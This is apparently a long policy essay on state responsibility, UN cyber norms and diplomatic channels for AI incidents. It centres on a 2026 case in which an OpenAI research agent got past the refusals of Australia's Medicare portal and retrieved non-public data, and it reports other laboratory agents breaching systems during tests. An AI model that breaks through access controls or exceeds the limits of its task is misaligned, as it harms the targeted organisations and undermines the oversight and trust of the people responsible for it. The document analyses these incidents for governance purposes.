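New Zealand said in 2020 that it was "not yet convinced" that international law contained a due diligence obligation specific to cyberspace. Britain argued in 2021 that states' description of the norm as non-binding showed that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that he saw states cooperating voluntarily, for instance through their computer emergency teams, but little sign that they thought the law required it.

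The doubters look for a rule specific to cyberspace and find too little state practice to support one. Supporters think a general rule already covers every activity on a state's territory, so they would require evidence only for an exception. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2024) takes the supporters' approach and applies the Corfu Channel principle to AI, because obligations that do not depend on a particular technology also apply to new ones. The supporters' reading of the judgment seems better, since the court referred to general principles and did not create a rule for mines. But it does not settle what the rule requires, and the doubters may worry mainly that a vague duty would oblige them to police the internet.

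Most countries have recognised the principle in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. The 2021 expert group kept the expectation among its voluntary norms and used the word "should", although CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a commentary from March 2026, claims that the group explicitly confirmed that the binding obligation applies. The commentary is more persuasive when it argues that nobody has ever applied the obligation. It gives the example of compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos from which criminals have defrauded people of an estimated $75 billion since 2020. The locations are well known, so ignorance cannot explain why the compounds still operate.

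A binding rule would also let B respond to a breach by A with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force that aim to make A comply. B must normally ask A to comply first, though it may act sooner if its rights are in urgent danger. The prospect of countermeasures would give A a stronger reason to supervise its companies. But it would also give B a legal argument for retaliating against A if B wrongly believed that A knew about the agent. A binding duty is therefore safer if it comes with an obligation to ask before acting.

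### Who answers for an AI agent?

Whether a state is responsible for what an AI agent does depends first on who runs the agent. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and other government bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, applies this rule to AI. He argues that a government that deploys an AI system for cyber operations cannot avoid responsibility for an act just because nobody ordered it. He would hold the government responsible for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable when it deployed the system, including those that follow from poor testing or supervision.

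The rule also applies outside the military. On Marques's reading, Britain would be responsible for the unauthorised actions that the UK AI Security Institute's agents took in July 2026 if those actions breached an obligation to another state. The institute's tests make accidents less likely in the long run, so the rule creates a legal risk for government work that other states have reason to want.

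Outside space law, a private developer's act counts as the state's own only if the state directed, controlled or adopted it. An ordinary licence or safety inspection is not enough. If a ministry hired the company in A to probe B's grid and told it how, A would be responsible. A would not be responsible if the company was cataloguing old software for its own customers, even if A's government had bought other products from it.

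B may not accept this distinction. At the UN in July 2026, a Russian diplomat, Alexander Radovitsky, called the "militarisation of the private sector" a threat, according to the Kommersant report *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in action"). He complained that large technology companies present themselves as neutral while often working for their home countries' military and intelligence services. A government that holds this view will probably give little weight to an assurance that a company acted alone.

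For a private accident, the main legal route is therefore due diligence, which concerns what the state did about the company's agent. Norm 13(c) refers to "internationally wrongful acts", and a company's accident normally is not one, but the Corfu Channel principle covers acts contrary to other states' rights. These acts can be the work of private actors and need not be attributable to any state, as Coco and Dias explain. If the doubters are right that no binding rule exists online, the UN norms, read literally, barely cover a private AI accident.

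Ireland limits even the binding rule to operations that affect another state's right and have "serious adverse consequences". An operation that left a province without electricity would probably qualify. An AI agent that entered a control network and left without changing anything might not, although B's cabinet could find that just as frightening.

### What a state must know, and when

A state's duty to act against malicious activity on its networks depends on what its government knows. New Zealand says that if a binding duty exists, it should apply only when a state has actual knowledge of the activity. Ireland thinks it can be enough that a state "ought to have been aware", which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Costa Rica also includes what a state should have known, and expects reasonable vigilance but not monitoring of everything on a state's networks. The 2021 expert group did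 not expect general monitoring either. It said a state should act if it is aware of wrongful activity or if another state notifies it in good faith.

In the blackout, the two standards would lead to different results at several points.

| Moment | If only actual knowledge counts | If A "ought to have been aware" |
|---|---|---|
| The company starts the agent and tells nobody | No duty | Usually no duty, unless earlier incidents should have alerted A |
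| The company sees the agent in B's grid and keeps quiet | No duty | Possibly a duty, if A should have been supervising the company |
| B calls A and gives details | A must look into it and act once it confirms the activity | The same, and B can ask why A did not know sooner |
| A finds the agent but cannot shut it down at once | A must do what is feasible | The same |

B's call matters under both standards because A can no longer claim ignorance. It is also the easiest step for B to take. The last row reflects that due diligence is a duty to make an effort and does not guarantee a result. Ireland judges what is feasible by the state's capacity, the seriousness of the operation and how much the state knows. A could fall short even after a prompt warning if it had never passed a law letting officials order a company to stop an agent.

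Like the consultation duty in Article IX, the actual-knowledge standard favours a government that asks no questions. A government that supervises its developers closely, receives incident reports and places its own testers in laboratories will learn about more accidents and so have more duties to other states. A constructive-knowledge standard reduces the advantage of ignorance, but it also lets a suspicious neighbour argue that almost any accident was foreseeable. The Corfu Channel judgment suggests a compromise, because the court considered how closely Albania was watching its coast and what a lookout would have seen. For AI, a tribunal could ask which reports a government required from its developers, whether anyone read them, and whether they would have revealed the problem.

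Coco and Dias argue that diligence starts long before an incident, and they propose measures including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and human involvement. They wrote in 2021, before companies had released agents that work on the open internet, but these measures suit such agents well. Costa Rica gives notifying the victim state of a cyber incident as an example of diligent behaviour, and this measure matters even more for reducing miscalculation. On its view, a government that discovers the agent before B does has a legal reason to tell B.

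### Volt Typhoon and the record of compliance

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had broken into American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. It mostly used the victims' own administrative tools, which made it hard to detect. The agencies found the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt the systems in a crisis or conflict.

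China denied involvement, and one of its government agencies claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present understood this as an indirect admission. The United States may conduct similar operations. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. President Trump denied this.

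Volt Typhoon did not clearly break norm 13(f). The hackers gained access, but the agencies did not report any damage or interruption of service. The norm applies when an activity damages infrastructure or impairs its operation, and international law does not clearly prohibit spying. A state can therefore prepare to shut off a rival's water and still claim to respect the norm.

This gap makes AI accidents more dangerous because a stray agent, like an intruder secretly preparing for sabotage, may enter quietly with a valid password and do no immediate harm. After Volt Typhoon, an American utility that found a foreign agent in its network would probably start with a higher suspicion than the 20% assumed for B, so a call from the agent's home state would reassure it less.

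A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid fits the norm's wording better. On 23 December, six months after a Russian expert joined the consensus on the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia has denied responsibility.

Some conclude from this record that the norms are empty. ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* argues that they have no real enforcement mechanism, and that the Security Council veto protects the five permanent members, including the United States, Russia and China, from any action over their own violations. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* takes a similar view of accountability, arguing that the main cyber powers are unlikely to accept meaningful limits on their AI capabilities,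 whatever the UN agrees.

Defenders can answer that the norms at least give states grounds to call an attack a violation. In July 2022 a cyberattack disrupted Albania's online government services. That September the United States blamed Iran and said it had disregarded a norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, which denied the accusation. Calling an attack a violation of a norm that the attacker had also accepted may help a small state win support from others. The norm did not stop the attackers, and hackers disrupted Albania's border control system a few days after the accusation.

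There is evidence for both conclusions because they concern different effects of the norms. The norms seem to have done little to restrain states that want access to a rival's infrastructure, but they have helped governments explain their accusations afterwards. An AI accident differs from both cases because A's government does not want to keep the agent in B's grid, and B needs an explanation before it accuses A. A state that ignores norm 13(f) when it suits its strategy may still answer a request under 13(h) when it has nothing to hide, though B would have more reason to doubt the answer.

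### The permanent mechanism and AI

In July 2025 a UN working group on ICT security finished its final report, which the General Assembly later endorsed. The report's main result was a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes how it works. All UN members meet each year for four years and hold a review conference in the fifth. Two smaller thematic groups prepare practical work between the annual meetings. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block them. The mechanism keeps the eleven norms and the contact directory. The long-running disagreement over whether new rules should be legally binding also continues. At the first full meeting, from 20 to 24 July 2026, Russia and others wanted new rules to be binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted them to stay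 voluntary, Kommersant reported.

The 2025 report dealt with AI only briefly. It noted that language models had made malicious activity easier, and states agreed that it was important to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize AI threats. The United States and Israel opposed detailed treatment because they thought it was outside the mandate of the working group and the new mechanism.

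AI featured prominently in the July 2026 debate on threats, mainly as a tool for attackers. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary that staff prepared with AI tools and then checked, describes states' concerns that AI finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers. Some states also wanted the Global Mechanism to avoid repeating other UN discussions about AI. An accident caused by a developer's AI agent could go unaddressed in either forum, because cyber diplomats may see it as a matter of AI governance and AI officials may see it as a matter of cybersecurity.

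EU Cyber Direct recognises part of this problem, saying that AI brings forms of autonomy that "strain norms written for human-directed conduct". Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who chairs the mechanism, also co-chairs the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EU Cyber Direct sees this as an opportunity, but expects the two discussions to run separately unless somebody deliberately connects them.

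States could address accidents without writing a new norm. They could agree that norm 13(h) covers requests about any harmful activity, malicious or not, and that 13(c) includes harm from private actors. They could also test the contact directory with a simulated AI accident. Each step would still need consensus to become official, and the thematic groups can only make suggestions. If states keep excluding outside experts, the groups will also lack some of the people who know how AI agents behave. By EU Cyber Direct's count, states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in the mechanism, and did not have to give reasons.

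The thematic groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. One group, facilitated by Egypt and Australia, will deal with new threats to critical infrastructure, including the effects of new technology. An OpenAI agent accidentally entered Australia's Medicare portal earlier in 2026.

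## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, 2026

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website lets researchers look up totals, such as how often doctors claim for a given service. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the site. Reuters thought this might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after an OpenAI agent hacked a government portal"). Australia and the United States are close allies and the damage was slight, so the conditions were about as good as a government could hope for in such an accident.

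### From the intrusion to the announcement

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got past the restrictions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

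OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that mailbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

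Services Australia's security team opened the email the next afternoon, began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email. Some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before Canberra was ready.

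On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident to reporters in New York. He said the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was helping with a forensic investigation. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated it in October before a parliamentary inquiry into AI. He told the inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not.

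| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows and Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia checks the claim | 11 to 15 September | Four days |
| Word reaches the prime minister's office | By 19 September | Nine days after the email |
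| The public learns | 24 September | 14 days after the email |

There were 83 days of silence between the intrusion and the email, or 84 if counted from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. Nearly two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records.

### What each side says

Albanese and OpenAI agree that the access was unauthorised, and neither has found any sign that the agent read patients' records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its earlier email to Services Australia, the company had also disclosed that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and that it created a small test file on the server, which changed the system.

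The assurance about patient records still depends heavily on OpenAI's own review because Australia has not published its forensic findings. According to the news site Arab48, the Associated Press reported that the information the agent took later became publicly available, which would make the loss even smaller.

OpenAI and Albanese gave different but compatible accounts of the agent's behaviour. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking for answers to questions about Australia. Albanese stressed that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

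The least settled question is how to interpret the agent's contacts with three other bodies that Albanese named: the Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and Victoria's health department. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, called these contacts "entirely normal" and said the agent had seen only public information there. But the timeline from the tabled documents includes the failed attempt on the institute's unpublished data. Marles may have been referring only to what the agent obtained. A failed attempt on one health agency an hour before a successful one on another is still important evidence for a government trying to work out an intruder's purpose.

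### Other intrusions by laboratories' agents

The Medicare case was small compared with other AI incidents in 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test took part in the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government website"). Those incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the agents were supposed to attack something, whereas the Medicare agent attacked a government while working on a research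 question about health spending.

### What the silence cost

The flaw in the portal stayed open until at least mid-September, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could have found it too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By September the traces of the June intrusion were almost three months old. An early warning would have let Services Australia fix the flaw and look for other intruders while the evidence was fresh.

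The delay also damaged trust. According to HeadTopics, Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email. It is unconfirmed whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then, but his security team had known for weeks. A minister who later learns that a company withheld this information while discussing AI with him will probably be less willing to trust its next assurance.

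OpenAI also chose a form of notice that made a slow reply likely. It emailed the mailbox for public tip-offs about a "security vulnerability", much as an outside researcher who had found a flaw would. Agencies receive such reports routinely, but news that a foreign company's agent has been inside a government server should go to a duty officer. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write the email. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, complained that OpenAI's notice was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong address.

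### Why a friendly state's reaction matters

Albanese complained to Altman, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and ordered a review, but described its direct effects as minor. His calm owes a lot to Australia's alliance with the United States. The two countries' intelligence agencies work together every day, and the Australian government had no reason to think that the United States would use a health-statistics site to prepare an attack. The incident therefore resulted from inadequate monitoring of the agent rather than hostility, and news of it then passed slowly through OpenAI and the Australian government.

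Other developers can also infer from the reaction what to expect if they disclose an incident. OpenAI faced bad publicity and a parliamentary hearing, but it will not face criminal penalties. If Australia had prosecuted, the next company to find something embarrassing in its logs would have had a stronger reason not to report it. But a developer might also conclude from such a mild outcome that a three-month delay has few consequences.

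### A hypothetical: the same facts between rivals

In a hypothetical version of the incident, the agent belongs to a Chinese developer and the Australian Signals Directorate spots it on its own in July. Neither happened, but the directorate did say in October that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

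Its analysts would have seen an intruder from China try one health agency, move to another, get in without a password, list the files and write a test file to see whether it could. Hackers preparing for later sabotage would do much the same. The absence of stolen patient records would not have been very reassuring, because an intruder who is only exploring takes little.

Canberra then asks Beijing for an explanation. Beijing asks its companies, and the developer truthfully answers that it knows of nothing, just as OpenAI did not find the real intrusion until August. Beijing denies everything. In September the developer finds the run in its records and emails a public mailbox. Canberra now knows the denial was false, and the developer's confession could be a cover story. In the earlier calculation, silence alone raised a suspicion of 20% to 47%. An honest denial that later proves false could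 raise it further, and would make the next denial less credible.

War would still be a very unlikely result. States routinely spy on each other's networks, and the usual response is accusations, expulsions or sanctions. The directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings about cyber threats last year, and one more intrusion into a statistics site might not have reached a minister. The danger would be greater if the same thing happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, or if the agent's research question led it to a hospital network.

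### The duties that existed in June

Australia's Criminal Code already made it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. That fits a human hacker better than a company whose software did something its staff had not asked for. HeadTopics reported that the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press considered this unclear. The government's taskforce set out to check whether the law had been broken, though officials told the broadcaster ABC at the start that this seemed unlikely. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they made no finding on whether one took place.

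OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Australia. Australian organisations must report serious leaks of personal information they hold, and operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks on their own systems, but neither rule covers a company whose agent breaks into another organisation's systems. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that reporting such breaches was currently voluntary. California requires large developers to report certain grave AI incidents, but the reports go to a Californian agency, and the definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

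The United States had no duty to notify either. The binding convention on early notification covers only nuclear accidents. Norm 13(j), one of the eleven UN norms, encourages responsible reporting of software flaws, but it is voluntary and leaves governments to regulate companies. Due diligence would have required the United States to act only on what it knew or, on the stricter view, ought to have known. In June it could hardly have known anything. The stricter view is more relevant after the Hugging Face attack, because a vigilant government might then have asked every large developer what else its agents had done.

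### Australia's review and the measures of November

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a rapid review with the signals directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

Accepting a recommendation to consider something commits a government to little. In recommendation 3, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, the reviewers ask the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. In recommendation 4 they propose encouraging prompt reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting the people who make them. In recommendation 8 they suggest considering criminal penalties for the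 worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that takes no reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its model. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The government went further on reporting in its own announcement the same day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the six duties it proposes for companies that make the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia:

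- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. None of this is law yet. In September Charlton expected a bill before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce it in 2027. Piper Alderman points out that the government has not defined a frontier company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly". The six duties also do not single out open-weight models. Anyone can run these models without the developer's knowledge, so a regulator may be able to affect them only through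 an assessment before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic support compulsory reporting, at least in principle. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would back it, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), and Anthropic also welcomed it. A reporting rule is fairly easy to accept for a company that has already apologised for reporting late, so the companies' support is weaker evidence of how they would respond to the penalties or the evaluators.

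In a letter of 12 October, the parliamentary committee advised placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Critics accused the government of vetting the letter before its release (The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted*, 2026). The committee's final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), made 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory. It suggested that laboratories training their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes. This matters because an evaluator who sees only what a company does in Australia would probably have missed the Medicare run.

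Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks fines are useless against companies this rich and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. The committee is more concerned that companies report honestly, so it would bar regulators from penalising a company based on what it must disclose about an intrusion, but let them investigate by other means. Piper Alderman notes that the government's November announcement did not mention this protection, although recommendation 4 leaves room for it.

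Walsh and the committee disagree less than they seem to. A law could punish executives for hiding an intrusion or neglecting obvious precautions, and still protect the contents of a report made promptly. Protecting reports is more urgent for preventing miscalculation, because a victim state needs the facts long before it needs a conviction. But late reports should not be protected. Otherwise, the protection would have covered the email OpenAI sent 29 days after its staff wrote up the intrusion.

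In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. The September delays suggest his concern is justified, since a rule that speeds up reporting does not help if the reports wait in the same queue.

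### Would the proposed duties have helped?

The norm of due regard had the best chance of preventing the intrusion. OpenAI could have built the agent to stop when a site refused a request, and had people or software monitor it for attempts to get round a refusal. Kwon's description of the new monitoring suggests that these precautions were feasible. Blocking Australian government sites was not an option, because the agent needed public statistics and the portal exists to provide them. It is less clear whether a legal duty would have produced the precautions in time. Health care counts as critical infrastructure, but a standalone statistics site might not, and a developer careful only around power grids and hospitals would have left the portal exposed.

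Prior consultation would have achieved almost nothing, because a question about medical spending gives nobody a reason to contact the Australian government. But even a rare fault becomes likely over enough runs, so OpenAI had reason to give all governments a general warning that such tests were under way. Even with a label on the agent's traffic, a warning would have done little for Services Australia, which had not detected the agent and so had no suspicious activity to match to the warning.

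If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days sooner. It would still have known nothing for the first 57 days. Shortening that period would require companies to look continually for misconduct by their agents, and OpenAI looked only after the Hugging Face attack forced it to. A reporting deadline alone could even discourage companies from looking, because they would not have to report misconduct they hadn't found. Regulators would have to require the search as well, and evaluators inside the laboratory could check that it happens.

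A call to a staffed government desk could also have cut the time it took to inform the prime minister's office from nine days to a few hours. The UN's directory of contact points would not have given OpenAI a number to call, because it connects governments with one another. OpenAI would have had to tell Washington, which would then have had to pass the message on. That extra step adds little between allies, and Australia's plan to make companies report directly is simpler.

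Direct reporting works in Australia because a regulator there can threaten OpenAI's business. The company sells its services in the country and is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. It does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so it would have little reason to comply with a notification law in either country. If one of its agents strays into a Chinese hospital network, the US and Chinese governments will have to talk to each other.

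## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have published almost nothing about how it will work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called such a hotline "a step in the right direction". He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

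### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks from AI.

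In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. The agreement covers only the last step. Software can still detect a supposed launch, estimate how reliable the warning is and draw up the options, so a president could order a strike because of a false warning without breaking the agreement. It also leaves both countries free to use AI to attack each other's warning systems. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers it an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear systems, The Straits Times reported.

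The Geneva talks did not continue under the new US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Contacts resumed in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi that their governments would talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held an AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the officials who negotiate over tariffs also started the talks on AI accidents.

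### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate summaries on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
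| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral channel "for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American text would exclude an ordinary AI agent that accidentally enters a hospital network. Nobody in Washington seems to read the text that way now, but a later official could do so to avoid an awkward call.

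The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also stated that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan connects this to the Lima statement, although the Chinese wording is broader and does not mention nuclear weapons.

### What happened in November

Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

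Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, a far wider rule. An automated cyber defence that shuts down a foreign server would break the wider rule but probably not the narrower one.

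No agreed text exists to settle the difference. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's but does not mention military operations. When reporters asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, "President Donald Trump spoke with his Chinese counterpart Xi Jinping").

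The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange that both governments had promised for November. It is unconfirmed whether officials also held a separate session, or whether anyone can yet place a call on the channel. The public results that month were an oral understanding about military AI, known mainly from one side's account, and a repeated promise to build the channel.

The two militaries have also been holding talks. On 2 and 3 November defence officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communication, and from 18 to 20 November a working group in Shanghai discussed unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. In September the two countries had agreed to speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation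 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the AI channel would connect to these military contacts, although an incident such as an AI intrusion into a power grid could fall under either.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

A more detailed plan came from outside government. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security that helps inform the official talks. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang both took part. Their proposals, discussed earlier as possible models for a duty of non-interference, appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026).

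Under Sisson's rule, only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on strategic infrastructure or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Her reason is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by a hacker, and the country under attack might be unable to tell any of these from a deliberate attack. The rule does not forbid these attacks, but it would make them easier to interpret, since a victim that trusted the rule could assume that the attack was intentional. That assumption would also make a real accident more dangerous, because the victim would be slower to accept that software had attacked by itself.

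Jiang proposes banning autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, protecting civilian sectors, and setting a red line that keeps AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control." Without one, two militaries could both truthfully say that a human was in control, even if one had an officer approve each target and the other had an officer who switched the system on that morning and could in theory switch it off.

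He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that automated defences on both sides could retaliate against each other before any officer has understood the exchange. A government could use the hotline to describe an unusual operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

"Still under investigation" may be the most useful of the three messages because a government can send it within minutes without knowing what happened. In the imagined version of the Medicare case, Beijing honestly denied everything, and the denial later proved false. Replying that it was looking into the matter would not have damaged its credibility. But a state cannot repeat this reply for weeks, and an attacker could use it to stall.

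Some Chinese scholars use "red line" in a different sense. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a reply to an earlier paper by Sisson, uses the term for sensitive areas in which the two countries should not expect to cooperate. Xiao wants each side to define these areas clearly and then stop enlarging them. Jiang's red lines are acts that neither military may commit. If negotiators confused the two meanings, they could agree to "respect red lines" when one side meant to promise restraint and the other meant to rule out cooperation on a subject.

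Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Why NC3 is singled out

Xiao quotes Sisson as saying that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is. The case for protecting nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) first therefore depends on how bad a mistake there would be and how easily one could happen.

A mistake could easily happen because much of the equipment also serves conventional war. American early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, whatever warhead the missile carries. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States used them to spot Iraq's conventionally armed Scud missiles. In a war over Taiwan it would use their successors to warn its bases in Japan and Guam of Chinese conventional missiles. China's armed forces would then have a good reason to disable the satellites or hack their ground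 stations, even if Beijing was not considering nuclear weapons. But officials in Washington would see an attack on their nuclear warning system, which is also what an enemy would do just before a nuclear first strike.

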